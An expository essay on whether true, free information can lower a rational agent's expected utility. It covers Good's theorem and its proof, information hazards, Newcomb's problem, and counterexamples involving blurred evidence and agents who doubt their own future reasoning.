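# Can True Information Harm a Rational Agent? The Updateless Answer and Its Critics

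## What it means for information to harm someone

Decision theory is the study of how someone with given beliefs and aims ought to choose. In a classic result from 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who chooses by the theory's usual standard never expects to lose by learning something true at no cost. But philosophers and statisticians have since described agents who reason well by ordinary standards and would still refuse free, true information, and in some cases would pay to avoid it. These scholars disagree about what, if anything, has gone wrong in those cases.

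In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth describes a charming stranger who offers a bettor at the horse track an opinion about which horse is likely to win. Listening is free, and even if the stranger is lying or clueless, the bettor would learn something true, namely what the stranger said. Listening could still harm her, because the stranger may want to mislead her, and she may doubt that she can ignore a useless opinion or give a persuasive one only the weight it deserves. A bettor with such doubts might sensibly place her bet first and listen afterwards.

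The general question is whether an agent who reasons well, before receiving true and free information, can expect it to make her do worse. Several of these words have technical meanings, which a small example can make clear.

### Credence, policy and the value of information

Two horses, A and B, race tomorrow. A bettor can bet on A, bet on B or keep her money. A bet wins her $1 if she picks the right horse and costs her $2 if she does not. She can read an accurate weather forecast before she decides. In Neth's version of the example, she thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely, and she gives A a 3/4 chance of winning in the rain and B a 3/4 chance in the sun.

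A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, written as a probability between 0 and 1. The credences she has before the learning in question are her prior. The bettor's prior covers four possibilities:

| | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Sun | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome, here in dollars. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the act will have that outcome. That is, EU(f) = Σ p(ω) · u(f(ω)), where ω runs over the possible states of the world, p is credence, u is utility, and f(ω) is the outcome of act f in state ω. Each column of the table adds up to 1/2, so a bet on either A or B is worth ½ × $1 − ½ × $2 = −$0.50. Keeping the money is worth $0, so without the forecast the bettor doesn't bet.

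Now suppose she reads that it will rain. The standard rule for revising credences is conditionalization: on learning E, the new credence in H is the old credence in H given E, or p(H and E) divided by p(E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into steps. She first sets to zero every possibility that the evidence rules out, here the whole bottom row. She then multiplies what is left by a common factor so that it sums to 1, which turns 3/8 and 1/8 into 3/4 and 1/4. The factor is common because the news of rain is equally true in both remaining possibilities, so she has no reason to change their ratio, and "rain and A wins" remains three times as likely as "rain and B wins". By these new credences a bet on A is worth ¾ × $1 − ¼ × $2 = $0.25. If the forecast is sun, the same calculation favours B.

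A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, such as "bet on A if the forecast is rain and on B if it is sun." The bettor has nine policies, since she can pair any of three acts with each of two forecasts. Three of the nine are constant policies, which assign the same act to both forecasts. A bettor who ignores the forecast follows a constant policy. The best constant policy is to keep the money, which is worth $0, and the best of all nine is the example above, which is worth $0.25.

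The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after learning it minus that of choosing without it, both calculated using the agent's prior. The forecast is worth 25 cents, so the bettor should pay up to that much to read it. If a piece of information had negative value, she should pay to avoid it. The definition uses the choice the agent will actually make after learning, even if it is a bad one. This doesn't affect the bettor in the race, who will follow the best policy after reading the forecast, but it matters a great deal for an agent who, after learning something, would depart from the policy she would have picked beforehand.

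### Bad luck and bad prospects

Suppose the forecast is rain, the bettor backs A, and B wins. She has lost $2 that she would have kept had she not looked at the forecast. By her own prior, she has a one in four chance of losing this way, whether the forecast is rain or sun. No side of the debate denies that a true tip can turn out badly. The harm is ex post, meaning that it appears when someone judges the matter after the information has arrived. Judged ex ante, before the information arrives, reading the forecast was still worth 25 cents, because it gave her a three in four chance of winning $1 and a one in four chance of losing $2.

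Neth says the real issue is whether learning can leave someone "foreseeably worse off". This would be ex ante harm, which in the terms above means that some free and true information has negative value by the agent's own prior. An agent would show that such harm is possible if she could work out in advance, with no mistake in her reasoning, that her choices will on average be worse if she looks at the information. A run of misleading tips is not evidence of this kind of harm.

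The proviso about her reasoning matters because the truth foreseeably misleads some people. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes an experiment in which subjects watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated the number of countries in Africa. Those who saw a larger number on the wheel tended to give a larger estimate. The number on the wheel was true information, but it had no bearing on Africa and made their answers less accurate. Someone who knows she has this weakness has a good reason to look away from the wheel. That reason comes from a defect in how she handles evidence, so the example doesn't show whether an agent without such defects could ever have a similar reason.

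### Information in other people's hands

Bostrom's paper is the usual starting point for discussions of dangerous knowledge, but most of it concerns cases where one person's knowledge harms someone else. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Typical examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a burglar's knowledge of where a family keeps its money and when they will be home. The burglar is better off for knowing, as Good's result would lead one to expect, and the family's loss poses no problem for the theory of rational choice. The same goes for much of what Bostrom lists under markets. For example, the owner of a used car knows whether it is any good and the buyer does not, so buyers offer little, owners of good cars decline to sell, and trades that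 would have suited both sides never happen.

A few of his hazards do come from a person's own knowledge. A blackmailer cannot extort anything from someone who has not heard the threat. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver may gain by putting on a blindfold where his opponent can see it. Knowledge can also make a person a target. Stalin's second wife, Nadezhda Alliluyeva, apparently took her own life in 1932, and the authorities attributed her death to appendicitis. Two doctors who had declined to sign the false certificate were later sentenced to death in a trial supposedly about other matters.

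These people are worse off because of what they themselves know, and they could have foreseen it. But the harm comes through someone else, who acts differently because of what they know or would do with the knowledge. Whether these cases show that free information can harm someone depends on what "free" means.

### What "free" excludes

A taxi driver takes a passenger to the theatre to see a murder mystery. Unhappy with his tip, the driver threatens to reveal the murderer. The passenger would gladly pay him to keep quiet, even though the information is true, free and takes two seconds to hear. This seems to be a clear case of a sensible person paying not to know something.

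The driver, however, threatens to damage the play. The passenger can still choose between going in and going home, but going in now yields a duller evening than it did a minute ago. Schwarz (2021), in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, discusses a similar choice between a crime novel and a biography, and his diagnosis also applies to the play. The fact that the gardener did it does not by itself make the play less gripping, because a play with a guilty gardener is as suspenseful as one with a guilty doctor. The passenger's credence that she will enjoy the play, given that the gardener did it, is therefore high before the driver speaks, but it is low afterward. Conditionalizing on "the gardener did it" alone would miss this change, because she has also learned that she now knows how the play ends.

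Schwarz counts the spoiled novel among his counterexamples to Good's result. Neth treats learning as cost-free only if the agent has the same acts to choose from before and after, and their outcomes keep the same utilities. By that standard, the taxi driver's news was not cost-free. Both describe the same facts, but Neth's stricter definition is more useful because it separates two roles that information can play. Information can guide a choice, and it can also be a pleasant or unpleasant part of the outcome. A spoiled ending plays the second role, as does grief. Bostrom imagines a dying mother whose son has been killed in a distant war. She will die in peace if the letter is slow to arrive, but spend her last days in despair if it comes quickly. She may well have reason to prefer the slow letter, and theories of choice can accommodate that preference without revision, just as they accommodate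 people's wish to avoid headaches.

Information is free, then, if acquiring it takes no money or time, means giving up no other opportunity, and does not itself change what the available acts yield. The conditions on time and opportunity exclude everyday cases, such as reading every review before buying a vacuum cleaner or pausing to reflect before braking at a red light. The last condition excludes the examples of the theatre and the letter. Much real-life reluctance to know things therefore falls outside the question. The remaining claim is that information can do harm purely through the choices it leads the learner, or other people, to make.

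### Newcomb's problem and two kinds of expected utility

In the horse race, a bet on A neither helps A to win nor provides evidence about A's chances. Expected utility is easy to calculate when acts are independent of the world in this way. How to calculate it becomes controversial when an act is evidence for something it does not cause. Tosses of a coin of unknown bias are an example of evidence without causation. If the first toss lands heads, a second head becomes more likely, even though the first toss has no influence on the second.

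The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor, someone who reliably forecasts her choice, has already put the $1,000,000 in box B if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

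| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome conditional on performing it, counting every correlation between the act and the world. If she takes one box, the predictor has very probably foreseen it, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, box B is very probably empty, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential agent therefore takes one box.

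Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. The predictor has already either filled the box or left it empty, and nothing the agent does now can change that. If q is her credence that the box is full, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. A causal agent therefore takes both boxes, and since the predictor will usually have predicted this and left the box empty, she usually leaves with $1,000.

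Philosophers disagree about which agent is rational. One-boxers point out that they end up rich. Causal decision theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* adds that they can still concede that a person who expects to face the problem would benefit from cultivating a disposition to take one box, because the predictor will then fill it. On this view, it may be rational to acquire that disposition and still irrational to leave the $1,000 behind once the boxes are in place.

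So the best plan and the best act at the moment of choice can differ, even for an agent who has learned nothing in between. If news arrives before she chooses, this difference can give her a reason to avoid it. Defenders of updateless decision theory (UDT) answer that her mistake is choosing afresh after each piece of news, and that she should instead follow, in every situation, the policy with the highest expected utility by the prior. They hold that an agent who does this never has a reason to pay to avoid information. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same claim for their functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT.

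## The proof that free information never lowers expected utility

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised a problem for the view that probability is a logical relation between a statement and the evidence for it. In his example, as retold by Torsell (2024) in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, a bettor is thinking of backing a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and a different one given everything the bettor knows about the race. On the logical view both probabilities are correct, so Ayer asked why she should bet by the one that uses more evidence.

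Good answered Ayer with this theorem in a three-page note, where he treated the matter as a question about choice. Ayer had asked about evidence a person already has, but the theorem concerns evidence she could still gather. Good replied that looking through one's own records is also an observation, and usually takes almost no effort.

### A tip on a horse

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with an even-money bet on the racehorse Red Rum. The bettor wins $1 if the horse wins and loses $1 if it doesn't. Suppose she gives Red Rum a 50% chance. The bet is then worth $0, and so is keeping her money, so $0 is the best she can do. Now a tipster offers her a free forecast. She thinks he is right 80% of the time, whether the horse is going to win or lose. Her prior is:

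| | Red Rum wins | Red Rum loses |
|---|---|---|
| Tip says "win" | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Tip says "lose" | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the tip is "win", her credence that Red Rum will win rises to 0.8. The bet is now worth 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60, and she takes it. If the tip is "lose", her credence falls to 0.2, the bet is worth −$0.60, and she keeps her money. She thinks the two tips are equally likely, so before she hears one, she values the tip at ½ × $0.60 + ½ × $0 = $0.30.

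### The proof

Good proved that the corresponding figure can never be negative. Let h range over the possible states of the world that determine what each act yields, here "Red Rum wins" and "Red Rum loses". Let e range over the things the agent might learn, here the two forecasts. Let u(a, h) be the utility of act a if h is true.

If she chooses now, she picks the act with the highest expected utility by her prior. Choosing now is therefore worth

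(1) maxₐ Σₕ p(h) · u(a, h).

If she first learns e, she conditionalizes, so her credence in h becomes p(h | e). She then picks the act that is best by her new credences, which is worth

(2) maxₐ Σₕ p(h | e) · u(a, h).

She doesn't yet know which e she will learn, so she weights each possibility by her prior credence in it. Learning first is worth

(3) Σₑ p(e) · maxₐ Σₕ p(h | e) · u(a, h).

By the definition of conditional credence, p(e) times p(h | e) is p(h & e). Multiplying the value of every act by the same positive number doesn't change which act is best, so p(e) can go inside the maximum, and (3) becomes

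(4) Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ p(h & e) · u(a, h).

The value of choosing now can take a similar form. Exactly one e is true, so p(h) is the sum of p(h & e) over every e, and (1) becomes

(5) maxₐ Σₑ Σₕ p(h & e) · u(a, h).

Lines (4) and (5) differ only in the order of the maximum and the first sum. In (5) the agent picks a single act for all the observations, while in (4) she picks an act separately for each one. Let a* be an act that gives the maximum in (5). For each e, the best act for that e contributes at least as much to the sum as a* does, so (4) is at least as great as (5), which completes the proof.

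A small table shows this for the bet on Red Rum. Each cell gives what an act contributes to expected utility under one forecast. For example, betting when the forecast is "win" contributes 0.4 × $1 − 0.1 × $1 = $0.30.

| | Tip says "win" | Tip says "lose" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | $0.30 | −$0.30 | $0 |
| Don't bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Best in each column | $0.30 | $0 | $0.30 |

Without the tip the bettor has to pick a whole row, but with it she gets the best cell in each column, and those cells must add up to at least as much as any row. So the average of the maxima is at least as great as the maximum of the averages. This is easy to get backwards, as Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* does in its verbal summary, though its equations are correct.

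### When the gain is zero

*The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) shows that free information strictly raises expected utility exactly when the agent has some credence that she will learn something after which the act she would have chosen is no longer among the best. Information that changes her credences without ever changing her choice is worth nothing. Suppose the bettor had started out 90% confident in Red Rum. A tip of "lose" would lower her credence to about 69%, but she would still bet, so the tip would be worth $0. A tip that is right 80% of the time has positive value for this bet only if her prior lies between 20% and 80%.

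Pettigrew also warns that the theorem is not obvious, since true evidence can mislead. In his example, someone thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 units of utility whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so she plans to stay in. She then learns, truly, that it is not raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so she goes out, finds that it is windy, and gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have had by staying in.

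Before she knows the weather, she can still expect to gain from finding out whether it is raining. She loses 2 units in wind, gains 6 in sun, and gains nothing in rain, when she stays in as she would have anyway. Her average gain is 4/3 of a unit.

### Taxing state by state

Ahmed and Salow explain the inequality with an analogy. The US government has a menu of tax regimes, each of which sets a rate for each income class, and it wants to maximize total after-tax income. Instead of applying one regime nationwide, it could give each state the regime on the menu that maximizes after-tax income there. Each state's after-tax income would then be at least as high as under any single national regime. Since everyone lives in exactly one state, the national total would be at least as high too.

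In the analogy, citizens stand for possible worlds, income classes for the hypotheses h, and states for the observations e. The size of a group stands for the agent's credence in it. A national regime stands for an act chosen without looking, and the patchwork stands for what she does if she looks first. The patchwork does not apply a regime that suits Wyoming to Alabama, where it might do badly.

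### Ramsey's picture

We can also see the result on a graph. Let q be the bettor's credence that Red Rum will win. Betting is worth 2q − 1, a rising straight line, and not betting is worth 0, a flat line. The value of the better act follows whichever line is higher, so it stays at 0 until q reaches ½ and then rises. This graph is convex, meaning that a straight line joining any two of its points never passes below it.

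The tip will move her credence from 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8. At those points the graph has heights of $0 and $0.60. The line joining them has a height of $0.30 at 0.5, where the graph itself is at $0, so the tip is worth the difference, $0.30. The same reasoning works for any number of acts, because the highest of several straight lines always makes a convex graph. The reasoning also requires that her present credence be the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, and conditionalization on a partition guarantees this.

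The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey drew this picture in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages first published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990). His agent can adjust what she does by small amounts, as someone can when deciding how warmly to dress. The graph therefore curves everywhere, and every relevant observation has some value, however little it moves her credence. The confident backer of Red Rum gets nothing from the tip because she can only bet or not bet.

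### Other discoverers, and Blackwell's ranking

Several people found versions of the theorem before Good. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce came close to the subject in the 1870s in his "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research". *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (Wible, 1994) describes it as an economic model for selecting scientific projects, so it deals with inquiry that costs something. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes asked whether someone should prefer to act on the probability that rests on more evidence, and found the question "highly perplexing". Ramsey apparently wrote his note in reply.

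The Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson published the first argument in 1931. Torsell explains it with coins drawn from a bag in which each colour has its own known bias. A gambler who sees the colour before each toss can bet differently on red coins than on blue ones, and her expected winnings are at least as high as if she had to make the same bet every time. Hosiasson's result covered only repeated bets of this kind, and her argument relied partly on assumptions about frequencies. The statistician Leonard Savage proved a general version in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which also set out the theory of choice that Good used. Good didn't claim much originality. He thought the main value of his note might be in linking Ayer's question to rational choice, a link that seventeen distinguished philosophers of science had missed.

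In papers of 1951 and 1953, the mathematician David Blackwell compared observations with each other, rather than only with no observation, as Good does. He ranked one observation above another if every agent would at least weakly prefer it, whatever her prior and whatever her decision. He proved that this holds exactly when adding random noise to the results of the first can reproduce the second. For instance, anyone who has a tip that is right 80% of the time can turn it into one that is right 70% of the time by reversing it whenever a die lands on six. The 80% tip is therefore at least as useful for any decision. Good's theorem is the extreme case, because enough noise removes all the information from any observation.

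Many experiments cannot be ranked this way. Suppose one tipster praises every winner but also some losers, while another praises only winners but misses some. Which tipster a bettor should prefer depends on the odds.

More recent work compares decisions instead of experiments. In *Making Information More Valuable*, Whitmeyer (2024) asks when a change in someone's options makes all information at least as valuable to her as before. This happens exactly when the value of her best act under the new options, minus the value of her best act under the old ones, is a convex function of her credences.

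New options can make information less valuable. In Whitmeyer's example, a doctor can apply a cast or do nothing for a patient whose hand may be sprained or broken. If the two injuries seem equally likely, she benefits from any evidence that makes one more likely than the other. But if the insurer also covers gentle exercises, which do fairly well either way, weak evidence becomes worthless to her because she would prescribe the exercises anyway. Adding surgery instead would not have this effect. It suits only a patient who almost certainly has a displaced fracture, so near the point where she was undecided, she would still choose between a cast and doing nothing.

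*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) proves that essentially the only way to make all information more valuable is to give the agent a second, separate decision alongside the first and add the two payoffs together. If the bettor on Red Rum could take a sure $0.70 instead of betting, the tip would be worth nothing, because she would take the money even after hearing "win". With a second bet in addition to the first, the tip would be worth at least as much as before.

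### "You can always ignore it"

People often defend free information with a quicker argument. If the tip is useless, the bettor can ignore it and do what she would have done anyway, so she has all her old options and some new ones, and cannot be worse off.

This argument is really about policies. With two acts and two forecasts, the bettor has four:

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Always bet | $0 |
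| Never bet | $0 |
| Bet only if the tip is "win" | $0.30 |
| Bet only if the tip is "lose" | −$0.30 |

Ignoring the tip means following one of the first two policies, the constant ones. The best of all four policies can't be worse than the best of those two. This is correct, but it concerns only the policies open to her, and the value of information depends on the policy she will actually follow.

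The agent in Good's proof never ignores information. In line (3), her later self does whatever then looks best. Under Good's premises these separate choices together form the best policy, which is why information never hurts her. She would therefore expect to gain from hearing the tip even if she couldn't ignore it afterwards. Once she has heard "win", she expects staying out of the bet to leave her 60 cents worse off than betting.

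The ability to ignore news isn't enough either. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, imagines a compulsive loser who conditionalizes correctly and then chooses the act with the lowest expected utility. In the bet on Red Rum he would follow the fourth policy, so the tip would cost him 30 cents on average. He could ignore the tip, in the sense that both constant policies are open to him, but he won't. If he knows this about himself, he should avoid hearing it.

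Savage's sure-thing principle gives a better informal argument. If someone would prefer one option to another whether she learned that a proposition was true or that it was false, she should prefer that option already. Pettigrew applies this principle to learning. Whichever forecast the bettor hears, she will think her informed choice at least as good as the one she would have made without it, so she should already want to hear the forecast. Like Good's proof, this argument depends on what she will choose after hearing the forecast and how she will then judge that choice.

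### The premises

"Free" already excludes costs and spoiled outcomes. The proof needs six further conditions:

1. *The agent goes by expected utility.* She uses it to choose in lines (1) and (2), and to value the prospect of learning in line (3). An agent who gives extra weight to bad outcomes may do otherwise.
2. *Her credences are precise.* Each proposition gets a single number. If she has only a range of probabilities, there may be no fact about which act is best.
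3. *She is certain that she will conditionalize and then choose the best act by her new credences.* It isn't enough that she will in fact do so. If she doubts her future reasoning, line (3) may not express what she expects from learning.
4. *The possible pieces of evidence form a partition.* Exactly one of them is true, and that is the one she learns. The step to line (5) breaks down if they overlap, as they may when she sees something indistinctly.
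5. *The state of the world doesn't depend on whether she looks.* The same p(h) has to serve for choosing now and for learning first. This can fail when other people react to what she knows.
6. *What she observes doesn't depend on what she will do afterwards.* Each e needs one probability, whichever act follows it. This can fail when someone has predicted that act.

Skyrms illustrates the fifth condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When the time comes to light it, he is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier to check.

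The last three conditions have counterparts in the tax analogy. Each citizen lives in only one state. Nobody's pre-tax income changes because the government has decided to tax by state, and nobody moves in response to the new rates. If people did move, a regime that looked best for Alabama might cause its taxpayers to leave.

The third condition is stronger than necessary. A glance in bad light may make someone more confident that a horse is limping without teaching her any proposition for certain, so she has nothing to conditionalize on. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds if she trusts the change in advance, meaning that her credence now in a proposition, conditional on her later credence in it being 0.7, is 0.7, and likewise for every other value. Ulysses lacks this trust because he expects the Sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless, but supposing that it will doesn't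 make him think they are any safer.

The first condition also leaves open which kind of expected utility the agent uses. In line (1), her credence in h is the same for every act, as in Savage's theory. Under evidential decision theory it can vary, because an act may be evidence about the world, and Skyrms shows that Good's theorem then fails. Pettigrew reports a more general result by Michael Nielsen about theories on which an agent evaluates an act by supposing that she performs it. Good's theorem holds for such a theory exactly when this supposition shifts credence from each possible world to others in proportions that don't depend on her credences. Some forms of causal decision theory meet this requirement, but evidential decision theory does not.

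Schwarz's more basic objection is that line (3) doesn't evaluate looking first as an act. Good averages over the possible observations using the agent's current credences, but Schwarz thinks he should use her credences on the supposition that she looks. Schwarz redoes the derivation this way and finds that it needs two explicit assumptions. The probability of each answer must not depend on whether she looks or on which act she chooses, and an act must be as likely to bring a given payoff after she learns the answer as it would have been if she had not. He also has to assume that choosing now is worth as much as the best act now available. This seemingly trivial assumption can fail for a causal agent if someone has predicted what she would choose uninformed.

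## Blurred evidence and learners who may misjudge it

Good's proof assumes that the agent learns exactly one of several mutually exclusive propositions and is certain beforehand that she will conditionalize on it. Both assumptions are doubtful for ordinary people, who don't always see clearly and have made mistakes before.

### The unmarked clock

Ahmed and Salow test the first assumption with a clock that the philosopher Timothy Williamson had described for other purposes. It has a blank face and one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. We can number these from 0 to 59. If the hand points to 53, a viewer who glances at the clock can reliably tell only that it points to 52, 53 or 54, and the same margin applies to every other direction. Before looking, she thinks all 60 directions are equally likely.

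She can buy either of two bets at 60 cents each. ODD pays $1 if the hand is at an odd number, and EVEN pays $1 if it is at an even number. If she doesn't look, each bet has an expected value of ½ × $1 − $0.60 = −$0.10, so she buys neither.

Now suppose she looks, and the hand is at 53. The glance leaves three positions open, and two of them are even. EVEN now seems worth ⅔ × $1 − $0.60, or about 7 cents, so she buys it and loses. At even positions she makes the opposite mistake:

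| Hand points to | Positions left open | Bet she buys | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 51, 52, 53 | ODD | −$0.60 |
| 53 | 52, 53, 54 | EVEN | −$0.60 |
| 54 | 53, 54, 55 | ODD | −$0.60 |

She can work all this out beforehand. The glance is free and gives her no false information, but she is certain to lose 60 cents by taking it, so she should pay up to that much to avoid it.

She doesn't correct for the error because she doesn't know exactly what her evidence is. If she knew that the glance had left exactly 52, 53 and 54 open, she could infer that the hand was at 53, since no other position has that effect. But for all she can tell, the hand is at 54 and the glance has left 53, 54 and 55 open.

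Good's proof fails at the step where it adds up p(h & e) over every e to get p(h). Each position of the hand is compatible with three of the things she might learn, so the sum comes to three times p(h), as if every citizen in the tax analogy lived in three states at once.

An obvious objection is that people can always tell what their evidence is, so this account of the glance must be wrong. Ahmed and Salow find that thought natural, but they find it just as natural that a glance rules out distant positions and leaves near ones open, and the two views conflict. They leave the dispute unsettled because their target is the claim that "look before you leap" is a platitude, and a platitude shouldn't depend on a disputed theory of perception. Their reply succeeds against that claim, but it doesn't establish that looking at such a clock would cost anyone money.

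Ahmed and Salow argue that the viewer can act on her credences even when she cannot tell what they are. Their example is Chrysippus's dog, which comes to three paths, smells that its quarry took neither of the first two, and sets off down the third. The dog acts sensibly on its belief about the quarry without having any beliefs about its beliefs. They also describe a variant in which the viewer knows what she will prefer. The hand stays visible slightly longer at odd positions, long enough for her to detect exactly where it is, but she cannot notice the extra time. After any glance she will favour ODD, with a credence of either 1 or ⅔. Buying ODD every time has an expected value of −$0.10 on her prior, so she should still not look.

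A third objection is that the viewer might reasonably think the middle of the range likelier than its edges. If the hand is at 53 and she gives that position a credence of 0.8, with 0.1 on each side, she buys ODD and wins. More generally, if her credence in each neighbouring position is y, she gives the wrong answer a credence of 2y and will buy the losing bet at any price below 2y dollars. Before looking, she would have refused it at any price above 50 cents. So whenever y is more than ¼, meaning that her credence in the true position is below ½, there are prices at which looking leads her to buy a losing bet she would have refused. Ahmed and Salow suppose that she has often had to guess the position at a glance, and has been right one time in three and never out by more than one. With that record, a credence of 0.8 would be overconfident.

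The viewer reasons correctly, conditionalizing on what she learns and maximizing expected utility. The only ideal she might fall short of is always knowing what one has learned, and philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires that.

### Making an act depend on a question

A camera that read the clock exactly could buy ODD at odd positions and EVEN at even ones, and win 40 cents every time. The viewer should let it place her bets, even if she never found out where the hand was. Ahmed and Salow propose a principle, Conditionality, that covers such cases. It holds that a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to any question whenever she can freely do so.

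They define a question as a partition whose members are the possible answers. Suppose someone must bet on heads or tails, and the question is whether it will rain tomorrow. She can now choose among four patterns, such as "heads if it rains, tails if it doesn't". Two of the four, "heads either way" and "tails either way", are her old options, so she loses nothing by having the other two. This is the "you can always ignore it" argument, which is sound here because she chooses the whole pattern in advance.

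The answers have to form a partition because a plan based on overlapping answers can be impossible to follow. For example, a plan to buy a car if it is Japanese but not if it has four-wheel drive gives conflicting instructions for a Toyota Land Cruiser. The principle assumes little else. It doesn't require expected utility, only preferences that numbers can represent.

Good's theorem follows from Conditionality if every observation gives the complete answer to some question that the agent could have specified in advance, and if choosing after she learns the answer has the same result as choosing the best pattern beforehand. The clock violates the first condition, and some risk-averse agents violate the second. Conditionality still holds in both cases, but only because it does not by itself determine whether the agent should look. It supports looking only when looking is a way to carry out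 the best pattern, which is not true for the viewer of the clock.

### Evidence about the outside world

Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, thinks the clock example is too easy for defenders of Good's theorem to dismiss, because it relies on a contested principle about margins of error to show that a person can have evidence without having evidence that she has it. He offers a case that doesn't need the principle. He starts from the view that perception can give someone evidence about the world itself, for instance that a wall is red, and not just about how the wall looks to her. But a white wall under red light also looks red. If evidence is always true, a person looking at that wall lacks the evidence that it is red, and she cannot tell that she lacks it.

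Suppose a learner is about to enter a room, where she will look at a wall and smell it. She is 99% confident that the wall is red sandalwood. She gives 0.5% credence each to white sandalwood under red light and to ordinary red wood smeared with sandalwood perfume. She has ruled out the two tricks occurring together. In all three cases the wall will look red and smell of sandalwood.

| The wall | Prior | What she learns | New credence in red sandalwood |
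|---|---|---|---|
| Red sandalwood | 0.99 | It is red and sandalwood | 1 |
| White sandalwood | 0.005 | It is sandalwood | about 0.995 |
| Red ordinary wood | 0.005 | It is red | about 0.995 |

If the wall is white sandalwood, her nose gives her the evidence that it is sandalwood, which rules out ordinary wood. Her eyes give her no evidence about its colour, though she doesn't realise this. Her credence in red sandalwood becomes 0.99 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.995. The same calculation applies to the perfumed wall. So her credence in red sandalwood is certain to rise, even though she will learn only truths.

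Suppose she can choose between a sure payment of $992,500 and a ticket that pays $1 million if the wall is red sandalwood. By her prior, the ticket is worth $990,000, so she prefers the sure payment. Once she is in the room, she will prefer the ticket, whatever the wall is like. Entering the room before she decides therefore costs her $2,500 in expectation.

Das shows that someone can always construct a choice like this when an agent's credence in a proposition is certain to rise. The agent must choose between a ticket on the proposition and a sure payment set halfway between her prior credence and the lowest credence she might end up with. This could not happen if her evidence came from a partition, because her prior would then be the average of her possible later credences, which could not all be higher than the prior.

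The economist John Geanakoplos showed that free information never does harm if it is true, the agent always has evidence of what evidence she has, and any two things she might learn are incompatible unless one entails the other. The philosopher Kevin Dorst defends the theorem by arguing that evidence always meets the last condition. But "the wall is red" and "the wall is sandalwood" can both be true, and neither entails the other. We could restore the condition by supposing that the red light also prevents the agent from learning anything by smell, but Das finds this implausible, since people with one faulty sense regularly learn things through the others.

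Another response is that she learns only how the wall looks and smells. Since it looks and smells the same in all three cases, her credence stays at 0.99 and she loses nothing. Das replies that this view leads to scepticism, because an infant having her first experience of a hand could be confident that the hand was there only if she had some reason, prior to all experience, to think illusions rare. He adds that people can misjudge appearances too. For example, someone who expects scalding water from a tap may for a few seconds mistake an icy sensation for a hot one.

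She could also conditionalize on having received the evidence instead of on the evidence itself. This removes the bias, but under the red light it would require her to give red sandalwood a credence of zero after correctly learning that the wall is sandalwood.

Of these ways out, limiting the agent's evidence to appearances seems to have the fewest drawbacks, since the problem it raises, how anyone gets from appearances to facts about walls, is far older than this case. Those who take it should say that Das has misdescribed the agent's evidence. On Das's own account of evidence, she makes no mistake at any point and still ought to decide before she enters the room.

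### Doubting one's own future reasoning

In Neth's examples, the evidence is clear, but the learner is unsure she will judge it correctly. Ann knows that a fair coin will be flipped twice. She can bet on heads or tails for the second flip, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can decline. Each bet is worth −$0.50, so she declines. She can see the first flip before deciding, and she knows that it has no bearing on the second. But she has a credence of ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy. If she did, then after seeing heads she would become 90% confident of tails and value a bet on tails at $0.70. By her present credences, that bet would still be worth −$0.50. Seeing the first flip is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars to her, which is negative for any ε above zero.

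The first flip could not have helped Ann in any case, so Neth adds an example in which it could. The coin now has an unknown bias, and by Ann's prior a first head makes a second head ⅔ likely. She may place a small bet, which wins or loses $1, or a large one, which wins $2 or loses $10. If she sees a head and conditionalizes, she makes the small bet on heads, which is worth about 33 cents. But she has a credence of ε that she will overreact to the first flip and place the large bet, which by her prior is worth −$2. The value of seeing the first flip is (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative if ε is more than 1/7. Neth sets her mistaken confidence in a second head at 90%, but at that figure the two bets look equally good to her. Any higher figure would make her choose the large one without changing the rest of the calculation.

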